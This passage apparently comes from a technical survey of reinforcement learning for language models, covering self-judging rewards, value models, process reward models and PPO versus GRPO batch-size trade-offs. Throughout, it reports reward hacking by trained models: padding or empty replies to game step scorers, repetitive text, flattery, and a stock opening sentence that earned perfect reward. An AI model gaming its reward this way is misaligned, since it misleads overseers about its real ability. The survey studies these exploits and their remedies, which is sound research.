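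The paper's remedy is a verifier that solves the problem without seeing the response, then compares its answer with the response's. The verifier's pass rate stayed very close to true accuracy, and it accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. However, this round of training didn't improve the actor's accuracy on average either, so the experiment supports using the verifier as a safeguard but not as a way to improve the actor.

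Self-judging can work when checking is much easier than solving. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. A solver has to search for the expression, but checking one takes only arithmetic. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewarded by its own verdicts, improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. For the base models, verdict accuracy dipped around step 200, as the actor began to exploit the verdicts, and then recovered. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with one of the two checking prompts but not the other. He et al. class this reward as external, but the verdict still comes from the model, so its reliability depends on the model doing the arithmetic correctly.

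Some systems train the judge alongside the actor. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends this so that the judge keeps up with the actor, but warns that the two models can develop a new, less obvious form of reward hacking. *J-Zero* (2026), which trains a problem writer, a solver and a judge together, tries to avoid this by requiring that the judge's training labels never depend on the judge's own scores. This removes the most direct way for the judge to reinforce its biases, but the labels are still not checked against anything outside the system.

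### Adding verified outcomes

The clearest evidence for anchoring labels to true answers is Shafayat and colleagues' comparison on DAPO-17k. They kept the starting model, problems and algorithm the same, and only the model trained on true answers kept improving. Verified answers aren't available for every task, so some systems combine them with the model's own judgement.

*AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about audio, keeps the outcome reward and adds a score from a periodically updated copy of the actor. The copy compares each response with the others in its group, giving 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The total reward is

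$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{self-critique}},$$

where the second term is the average over these comparisons. If the outcome reward is 1 or 0 and $\alpha$ is below 1, a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one. But when every response in a group is right, or every one is wrong, the outcome reward cancels out in a group baseline and the update depends entirely on the copy's preferences.

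When training Kimi K2 (2025), Moonshot AI had the model act as a critic of its own responses to open-ended requests, which have no automatic check, by comparing pairs of them against written criteria. The developers kept updating this critic on the model's latest responses to tasks that programs could check. This ties the critic's judgments on those tasks to verified results and keeps it up to date as the model's responses change. The updates ground its judgments on open-ended requests only indirectly, since learning to recognize a wrong proof may not help it recognize a shallow essay. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of these updates.

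Tools can also provide outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to correct the vote when a wrong answer is popular. Otherwise, that answer's share of the vote would grow from round to round.

### Stopping early and fixing the labels

If verified answers are scarce, they may be more useful for deciding when to stop training than for training itself. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO-17k, about 170 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. Stopping there preserves the early gains but can't extend them. The agreement reward can't replace the held-out problems, because it keeps rising as accuracy collapses.

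They also took the voted labels from the original model once and kept them fixed. Training reached similar accuracy and became much more stable, probably because the labels differ between problems and the actor can't change them, so giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns a high reward. The labels are still not checked against correct answers, though, so in the 60/40 example the actor would still learn answer A.

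Another option is to train on easier problems, where the most common answer is more often correct. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO-17k on which sampled answers agreed most, a selection that requires no true answers. Training remained stable for three passes and reached accuracy comparable to that of training on the whole set with true answers. All three remedies were tested on a single model.

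Other methods also rely more on strong majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a winning answer only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 settings. Both methods reduce the damage from close votes but don't protect against a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin.

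### Keeping minority answers alive

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards all the information in the losing answers, one of which may be right. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study a bonus that keeps rare answers from disappearing. If $N_a$ of $G$ responses give answer $a$, each of them receives a bonus of $-c\log(N_a/G)$.

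The size of bonus needed follows from the last moment before collapse, when $G-1$ responses give the leading answer and one gives another. The leading answer earns 1 more from the vote, and the rare answer earns $c\log(G-1)$ more from the bonus. The rare answer therefore survives if

$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)},$$

which is 0.51 for groups of eight. If the program adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation, the required value is two to three times higher.

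Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems, half of which had a wrong initial majority. With $c = 0.6$, at most 2% of the problems they tracked had collapsed to a single answer after 200 steps, compared with 66% to 79% without the bonus.

| | One attempt | Any of 32 attempts | Best of 32, chosen by a process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Votes only | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
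| Votes and bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus preserved more right answers but removed most of the single-attempt improvement. When a process reward model chose among 32 responses, the untrained actor did better than either trained one. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified actor trained on one problem, that a bonus treating all answers alike can keep an answer in the samples but can't change the order of the answers.

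### A separate judge

A frozen judge prevents the actor from changing the standard it has to meet, but the judge can still be wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, using verdicts from frozen language models that had no reference answers. The judges accepted more and more responses, yet none of the 12 combinations of actor and judge improved accuracy by more than 4 points. With true answers instead of verdicts, the larger actor gained 5.4 points. The smaller actor still gained nothing measurable, so its results don't show much about the judges.

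Judges that reason before scoring may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), actors earned nearly the maximum reward from every kind of judge. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120B, also rated their responses. Its ratings showed severe reward hacking in actors trained with non-reasoning judges, but they rose for actors trained with reasoning judges. Most of that rise came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The actors may have learned to write better responses, or they may have found a style that gpt-oss-120B also overrates. Human ratings would help distinguish these explanations.

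## Can the actor exploit errors in its value model?

An actor trained against a flawed judge can learn to write whatever the judge overrates. Value models also overrate some text, but the actor can't always exploit these errors. Whether it can depends on how the training program uses the value model's predictions. The program may subtract them from the reward as a baseline, substitute them for later rewards when it computes advantages (bootstrapping), or use them as reward.

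*Bringing Value Models Back*, the paper that introduced GenAC, claims that value modelling resists reward hacking, meaning that the actor can't easily raise its reward without doing the task better. It argues that a value model only supplies a baseline, which doesn't change the objective in expectation. This is right about baselines, but many systems also use value models for other purposes.

### As a baseline

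At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$. Suppose the actor announces too early that a problem is nearly solved. The true value after the announcement is 0.4, but the value model predicts 0.9. This error does not raise the announcement's advantage, which depends only on the final reward and the value predicted before the announcement. The tokens that follow get advantages that are 0.5 too low, but by the earlier proof about baselines, this does not change the expected gradient.

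The error only adds noise, raising the mean square of the advantage just after the announcement from 0.24 to 0.49.

GenAC's runs used $\lambda = 1$ and an automatic answer check, so they cover only this case. They measured the actor's accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of whether it exploits the value model's errors. A more direct test would be to plant an error in the value model and check whether the actor produces more of the text that the model overrates. Even at $\lambda = 1$, the guarantee has the exceptions described earlier, such as PPO's clipping and the filtering of truncated responses.

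### In bootstrapped advantages

When $\lambda < 1$, a token's advantage includes the value model's predictions made after that token, so the actor can gain by steering towards text that the value model overrates. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a perfectly fitted value model adds no bias at any $\lambda$, so the bias comes entirely from the value model's errors and depends on how long they last.

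To continue the example, suppose the value before the announcement is 0.5, and the actor is equally likely to make the announcement or to carry on calculating. Calculating leads to success 60% of the time, and the value model predicts this correctly. The announcement leads to success 40% of the time, but the value model predicts 0.9 for the next $n$ tokens before its prediction falls to the correct 0.4. If each choice counts as one token, calculating has an average advantage of +0.1. The announcement's average advantage is

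$$(0.9 - 0.5) + \lambda^n (0.4 - 0.9) = 0.4 - 0.5\,\lambda^n.$$

| λ | Announcement's advantage if the error lasts 100 tokens | Length of error at which the announcement overtakes calculating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.40 | 10 tokens |
| 0.99 | +0.22 | 51 tokens |
| 0.999888 | −0.09 | about 4,600 tokens |
| 1 | −0.10 | never |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, an error that lasts one sentence is enough to make the actor prefer the worse choice. At the λ in the third row, which still gives the final reward a weight of 40% after 8,192 tokens, the error must last several pages.

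Ordinary PPO corrects this error as training continues. As the actor makes more of these announcements, the value model trains on more of the failures that follow, and its prediction falls towards 0.4. The actor can exploit the error only until the prediction is corrected. This takes longer if the value model's targets are also bootstrapped, and it never happens if the value model is frozen, as in DVPO.

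Yuan and colleagues traced a collapse in response length, in plain PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, to a badly initialized value model. The actor was probably exploiting the value model's errors. GenAC's claim therefore doesn't extend to bootstrapped advantages, although the actor has little opportunity to exploit errors when $\lambda$ is very close to 1.

### As a reward

Using the value model's predictions as reward trains the actor to produce responses with high predictions. The simplest scheme gives the predicted value as reward after every step. A response with ten steps, each with a predicted value of 0.8, then gets a total reward of 8. A response with three steps at 0.9 gets only 2.7, although it is more likely to be right. The actor can therefore increase its reward by padding a response with steps that keep the prediction at 0.8, even if the value model is perfectly accurate.

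Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, found that actors exploited the value model when each step was rewarded with its value for a second, much stronger model. A strong model can still solve a problem after the actor has merely restated it, so restating the question earned a high reward, and the trained actors rephrased the question without ever solving it.

Paying the *change* in predicted value removes the incentive to pad. The intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the last prediction minus the first:

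$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T) - V(s_0).$$

A step that leaves the prediction unchanged now earns nothing. With a starting value of 0.5, the ten-step response earns 0.3 and the three-step response earns 0.4.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell studied payments of this form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to the reward at each step

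$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

They proved that this addition, called potential-based shaping, doesn't change which policies are best. For text generation with $\gamma = 1$, the additions over a response sum to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the prompt alone determines $\Phi(s_0)$. If the program sets $\Phi(s_T)$ to 0 for every finished response, every response to the same prompt receives the same total addition, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking depends only on the original reward, however wrong $\Phi$ is.

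| Payment | Ten steps at 0.8 | Three steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value after each step | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| Change in predicted value | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Change, with the value at the end set to 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the value model is the potential, the outcome reward and the shaping rewards from step $t$ onward add up to $R - V(s_t)$, the advantage at $\lambda = 1$. Shaping with a fixed final potential is therefore equivalent to using the value model as a baseline, and just as safe.

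The protection disappears if the program keeps the value model's last prediction instead of replacing it with 0. The total is then $R + V(s_T) - V(s_0)$, and the actor gains by inflating the last prediction. If two responses to the same problem are both wrong, but the value model predicts 0.9 at the end of one and 0.2 at the end of the other, the first earns 0.7 more for being more convincing. As long as predictions stay between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can't earn more than a correct one. But on problems the actor never solves, the totals for different responses differ only in the last prediction, which the actor can inflate.

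### Progress under a separate prover

A shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged may still be of little use if it adds no new information. Setlur and colleagues note that rewarding a step by its advantage under the actor itself gives the same update as the outcome reward alone (strictly, the same direction with a larger size). They therefore measure progress under a different model, called the prover. If $\mu$ is the prover and $\pi$ the actor, the quantity that multiplies each step's gradient is

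$$Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s_h, a_h).$$

The method credits each step only with its own progress $A^\mu$. If it also credited the step with the progress of later steps, the sum would be $R - V^\mu(s_h)$, and the prover's value would again be just a baseline. The method deliberately gives up the shaping guarantee so that the actor learns to take steps that help the prover.

A very strong or very weak prover can't distinguish good steps from bad ones, because it succeeds after both or fails after both. One family of provers samples $K$ solutions from the actor and keeps the best. If a step gives the actor a success rate of $q$, it gives this prover a success rate of $1 - (1-q)^K$. If two steps give the actor success rates of 0.1 and 0.2, that difference of 0.1 becomes 0.25 for a best-of-4 prover but only 0.03 for a best-of-32 prover. Setlur and colleagues also prove, in a simplified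 setting, that the actor improves more when the prover distinguishes steps well and less when the prover's ranking of steps conflicts with the actor's.

They trained verifiers to predict the prover's advantages and used them in reinforcement learning with 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. Accuracy on maths problems rose by 11 points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. Both gains were over 7 points larger than with a learned outcome reward alone. The smaller model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both actors, although they overtook it within a few updates.

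These early results come from old models, but they suggest that progress rewards can help even with a frozen verifier. The total reward included the outcome reward throughout, so the actor had an incentive to finish its solutions.

### Adding up step scores, or taking the lowest

Many process reward models score whether a reasoning step is correct instead of predicting success. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained one on human labels and used it to reward an actor. Standard reinforcement learning credits each reasoning step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. With this method, training collapsed at step 25, even when some problems also had a reward for the correct answer. By step 80 of training, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

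In one training example, the response began with three steps that only planned the solution, and these scored highly. Several later steps were wrong and got negative scores. Summing the scores gave the planning steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and the first wrong step −1.07, so the actor learned to plan without solving anything.

Their method, PURE, credits a step with the *lowest* score from that point on, and steps after the lowest-scoring one get no credit. In practice, the program multiplies each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for low scores:

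$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

The rest of the training code stays the same. In the planning example, even a softer weighting with $T = 1$ gave all nine steps negative credit, with the first wrong step getting the most.

If the reward is the lowest step score, ten steps scored 0.8 earn 0.8 and three steps scored 0.9 earn 0.9. Padding can't raise this minimum, but removing steps never lowers it, so the reward now favours saying as little as possible. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, the actor began exploiting this around training step 270 by writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scored these replies highly because it reads from left to right and has no information about whether a solution will follow.

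Another exploit came from the baseline. In one version, the program subtracted the average step score once for every step, which penalized responses with more steps. The actor learned to put its whole solution into one step, which left the reward model with nothing to compare. Subtracting a baseline per token instead fixed this.

The remedy for the empty replies was to add rewards for correct answers on 800 of the 8,000 training problems. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

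| Starting model | Before training | Answer rewards only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

With step scores, the actor also reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps it needed with answer rewards. But choosing the best checkpoint hides the later collapse of the runs without answer rewards. The 4-point gain from mixing the two rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes mostly from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, and the gain on the other four benchmarks averages 0.6 points. A better reason to mix the rewards is that doing so kept training stable.

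Training was no longer stable when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361, long and highly repetitive responses appeared that passed the answer check because their final answers were correct. By step 365, training had collapsed. Giving detected repetition a reward of 0 helped little, because the actor learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a critique model rewarded for matching human critiques also learned to exploit repetition, by repeating identical critiques.

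### Updating the scorer during training

A frozen reward model can't learn from the exploits that an actor discovers. Updating a process reward model usually requires new step labels, which are expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid this cost with PRIME, which needs only the outcome of each finished response. PRIME trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the actor and compares its token probabilities with those of a frozen reference model:

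$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}, \qquad v_\phi(y_{\le t}) = \sum_{i \le t} r_\phi(y_i).$$

PRIME uses cross-entropy training to make the sum of token rewards over a whole response predict the log-odds that the answer is correct. The running total $v_\phi$ serves as a value estimate for each prefix, much as in TPPO, and each token's reward is the change in that estimate. Padding that leaves the estimate unchanged therefore earns no reward. But PRIME doesn't hold the final estimate fixed, so the actor could still gain reward by inflating it. To guard against this, PRIME keeps retraining the scorer on the actor's latest responses and their true outcomes.

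Cui and colleagues tested this protection by freezing the scorer in one run. The frozen scorer told correct responses from wrong ones well at first, but it got steadily worse as the actor changed. Scorers that kept training got better, and the actors that used them did better too. The best scorer began as a copy of the starting actor, with no prior training as a reward model. It beat one first trained on 500,000 extra responses, perhaps because those responses came from other models.

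After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a run trained on the outcome reward alone. It reached the outcome-only run's final training reward in 40% of the steps, although each step took 28% longer. PRIME updates its scorer at every step, although *Bringing Value Models Back* cites it among implicit process reward models, which that paper describes as static evaluators.

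Cui and colleagues also compared two uses of the same scorer, as a baseline and as a reward. The reward version learned much faster, and they conclude that process rewards work better than value models. The two advantages are

$$A_t^{\text{baseline}} = R - v_\phi(y_{<t}), \qquad A_t^{\text{reward}} = R + v_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t}).$$

The two versions differ only by $v_\phi(y)$, the scorer's judgement of the whole response. If the scorer is accurate, this term is positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones, so it amplifies the outcome reward. The comparison also puts the baseline version at a disadvantage, because $v_\phi$ is on a log-odds scale. A success probability of 0.9 corresponds to a log-odds of 2.2, which is higher than the maximum reward of 1. Subtracting the probability instead of the log-odds would have been a fairer test. An ordinary value model with a linear output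 didn't beat using no baseline in this experiment either, but later work on pretraining and stabilizing value models has made that result less representative.

### Training on step scores alone

The clearest recent evidence on gaming comes from Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, with a frozen process reward model's scores as the only reward. They ran the experiment with two reward models.

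One of them, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, predicts the probability of success after each step, so it resembles a frozen value model. The actor's reward was this model's last prediction, which potential-based shaping would fix at 0. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The actor wrote elaborate but flawed solutions.

The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detects the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The actor answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so it received a perfect reward. The same weakness produced the empty replies in PURE.

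To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained actor's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. Accuracy barely changed, so the other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning.

Simpler audits wouldn't have predicted these failures. Rewording ordinary solutions changed a larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, so the model seemed insensitive to style until an actor had trained against it. Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and typically found words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". On new problems, these tokens raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but slightly lowered the Qwen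 model's, even though the Qwen model was the one the actor exploited completely within 100 steps.

The experiment was a harsh test because a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve very few AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward through correct solutions. An actor that already solves some of its problems might improve for a while before it starts to exploit the scores, as happened with PURE. The experiment also didn't test a scorer that keeps training on true outcomes, or one that supplements an outcome reward.

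### When the outcome reward is itself flawed

Using a value model only as a baseline protects against the value model's errors, but not against errors in the reward. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to any response that opens with a compliment. The correct value after a compliment is then 0.2 higher than it would be without the bonus, and an accurate value model will predict that. Its explained variance can be high while the actor learns to flatter. An accurate value model may also help the actor learn the exploit sooner, because it reduces noise in the training signal.

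Exploitation of these errors matters most on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained actors on clinical counselling and creative writing with a reward model that imitates human preferences. The reward kept rising, but scores on external benchmarks eventually fell. The habits that the reward model rewarded spread to most responses, and even to the actor's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score.

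Their remedy, Dynalize, corrects the reward during training. A language model periodically reads the actor's responses and writes penalties for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies the penalties to every response. With Dynalize, training could continue for longer and the actors did better on the external benchmarks. The gains persisted even when Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. A value model used with such a system would have to adapt to the changing penalties as well as the changing actor, because each new penalty changes the reward it predicts.

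## When is a value model worth its cost?

A value model that only supplies a baseline can't mislead the actor, but it still takes up hardware. Hou and colleagues note that it roughly doubles the memory needed for training. It also has to process every response, first to make predictions and then to train. In the experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, one of the two extra machines trained the value model and the other held a second copy that made the predictions, so a long training step never delayed the actor. One machine can do both jobs, but then each has to wait for the other. The value model's learning rate, pretraining and update schedule also need tuning. A generative value model needs still more compute, because it writes text before every prediction.

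With a value model, the actor needs only one response per prompt. An update with 128 responses can then cover 128 prompts, instead of 16 with groups of eight. Training can also use each response as soon as it finishes. If one response in ten is very slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow response, and the rest of the group can't be used until it finishes.

A value model can also assign credit within a response, which a larger group can't do. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that for a problem the actor solves half the time, doubling the group from 8 to 16 responses cuts the baseline's standard error from 0.19 to 0.13. Doubling the group also halves the number of prompts in a batch of fixed size, and the baseline is still the same for every token in a response.

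### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues used more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, to study when these gains justify using a value model. Their explanation focuses on the direction of the actor's update, which matters most because common optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's overall size.

Let $g$ be the true policy gradient, the one an unlimited number of responses would give with a perfect estimator. Let $\hat g_B$ be the estimate from a batch of $B$ responses. Two numbers describe an estimator. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average estimate and the true gradient:

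$$c = \cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g_B],\, g\big).$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The noise scale $\nu$ compares the variance $V$ of one response's contribution with the squared length of the average estimate:

$$\nu = \frac{V}{\|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_B]\|^2}.$$

Averaging $B$ responses divides the variance by $B$, so the estimate's mean squared length is $(1 + \nu/B)$ times that of its average. The extra length comes from noise, which on average adds nothing in the direction of $g$. The expected cosine between one batch's estimate and the true gradient is therefore roughly

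$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. When $B$ equals $\nu$, the cosine is about 71% of that limit.

Bootstrapping from a value model usually lowers the noise scale, because the advantages depend less on luck later in the response. But errors in the value model's predictions turn the average gradient estimate away from the true gradient, which lowers the alignment. GRPO avoids these errors because it doesn't use a value model, and without the division by the standard deviation, its average estimate points exactly along the true gradient.

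### Where the two methods cross

If PPO has lower alignment and a sufficiently low noise scale, it gives better directions at small batches and GRPO gives better ones at large batches. Setting the two approximations equal gives the batch size where they cross, with the subscript P for PPO and G for GRPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2}.$$

Suppose PPO has $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. Then

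$$B^* = \frac{0.36 \times 1{,}000 - 0.81 \times 100}{0.81 - 0.36} = \frac{279}{0.45} = 620.$$

The table adds a version of PPO that bootstraps less, with $c = 0.85$ and $\nu = 300$. All these values are invented for illustration.

| Batch size | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
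| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

With light bootstrapping, the crossover moves from 620 to about 5,500, where both cosines are near their limits and hardly differ. If PPO doesn't bootstrap at all, its value model is just a baseline and its alignment should be as good as GRPO's. The curves then approach the same limit without crossing, and the choice depends only on which estimator has less noise.

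Longer responses can move the crossover too. When the total reward lies between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues show that the variance of the basic policy gradient is at most $CH$, where $H$ is the number of actions and $C$ bounds the average squared gradient of a single action's log-probability. The bound grows in proportion to $H$ because the contributions of different actions are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up. If both noise scales grew tenfold, the crossover in the example would move from 620 to 6,200. But this is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that the noise scales grow in proportion to $H$.

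### Measuring the gradients

Wei and colleagues checked this account on two simulated control tasks, where the networks are small enough to measure the true gradient closely. The actor swings a pole upright in Pendulum and controls the joints of a running robot in HalfCheetah. For each checkpoint, they estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts, then measured the cosine between that estimate and gradients from smaller batches. The formula predicted these cosines with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

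In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards. PPO's noise scale was lower than GRPO's in 66 of 90 comparisons, so a value model often reduces noise, but not always. Alignment fell most for the version of PPO that bootstrapped most, and it kept falling as training went on.

GRPO's noise scale grew with the length of the task, but not in proportion to it. In HalfCheetah it rose almost fourteenfold, from 144 to 1,949, when the task went from 5 actions to 25, but only roughly doubled, to 4,032, when the task went from 25 actions to 200. A developer therefore can't calculate the right batch size from the task's length.

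### Results in control, maths and terminal tasks

In the training runs, PPO and GRPO used the same actor objective and the same number of responses per update. PPO used one response per prompt and GRPO usually used 16. Three versions of PPO used length-adaptive λ with different values of α, where a higher α means less bootstrapping.

The maths runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to carry out tasks by typing commands, in up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Wei and colleagues counted a method as leading if it was ahead by more than twice the standard error. The table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO led or PPO no longer led.

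| Task | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
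| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO leads throughout |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Tie from 256 | PPO leads throughout | PPO leads throughout |
| Maths | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal agents | – | Tie at 2,048 | Tie at 2,048 |

GRPO generally needed larger batches to match PPO on longer tasks than on shorter ones, and larger batches in HalfCheetah than in the simpler Pendulum. As batch size grew, it overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO in most settings but usually only matched PPO with lighter bootstrapping.

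The cosine formula doesn't explain every entry. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, a batch of 65,536 should give GRPO a cosine of about 0.97, but two versions of PPO still led. This may be partly because the noise scale rises again as a run approaches its best score. The formula also describes only one update, while PPO and GRPO follow different paths over thousands of updates.

These are the average test scores for the language models. The maths average covers five benchmarks, and the terminal average covers Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite.

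| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
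| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On maths, using a large enough batch mattered more than the choice of method. Increasing the batch from 4 to 1,024 responses raised GRPO's score by 8 points, while the best version of PPO beat GRPO by at most 2.7 points. The value model made a bigger difference on the terminal tasks, up to 5.9 points at a batch size of 512.

### The cost in GPU-hours

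Comparing scores at equal batch size ignores the computation that the value model uses, so Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time that an efficient version of each run would need. For terminal agents, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO tied with both versions of PPO and used 18% to 29% less computation. On maths, GRPO with a batch of 1,024 scored highest of all the runs, and every run with a larger batch used more GPU time.

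The estimates leave out the initial training of the value model, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal agents. A developer who trains a value model for a single run would use about 141 GPU-hours in total, still less than half of 342. The estimates also leave out the processors that run the terminal environments. Including them would favour the smaller batch, since processor time grows with the number of attempts.

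PPO with a batch of 128 responses matched GRPO with a batch of 512 only on the two test benchmarks. On 500 held-out tasks from the same collection as the training tasks, PPO scored 56.1 and GRPO scored 61.5. With a batch of 128, GRPO scored 52.7 on these tasks, so PPO was still better at the same batch size.

Generating text took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in the terminal runs. A value model is most attractive when generating attempts takes up this much of the GPU time, or when each attempt also uses paid tools or a language model as judge.

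### How far the results reach

The terminal results come from nine runs, one for each combination of method and batch size. Their error bars come from testing each trained model eight times, so they don't include the variation between training runs. The maths results use three seeds.

Every run also had a fixed number of updates. GRPO with a batch of 128 might have caught up if it had used the computation saved by small batches to train for more updates.

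Both value models had privileged inputs. On maths, these were the reference answer and a solution, and removing them changed test accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Explained variance fell from 0.97 to 0.53 at the last token but was almost unchanged at the start of a response. For the terminal agents, the value model could read the target state and the tests that graded each task. Wei and colleagues didn't train a terminal agent without these inputs, so part of PPO's advantage there may depend on information that isn't available in other tasks.

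The study used one small language model in each setting and didn't vary the value model's size. The maths and terminal tasks also differ in many ways besides length, so only the control tasks isolate the effect of length.

### Other comparisons with group methods

VAPO, SAO and BPCO have achieved strong results with value models. Hou and colleagues trained SAO and GRPO with 128 responses per update, using 16 prompts with eight responses each for GRPO. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so they also trained a version with SAO's filter, which excludes tokens whose probabilities have changed too much.

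| Benchmark | GRPO with the filter | SAO with the filter only | Full SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
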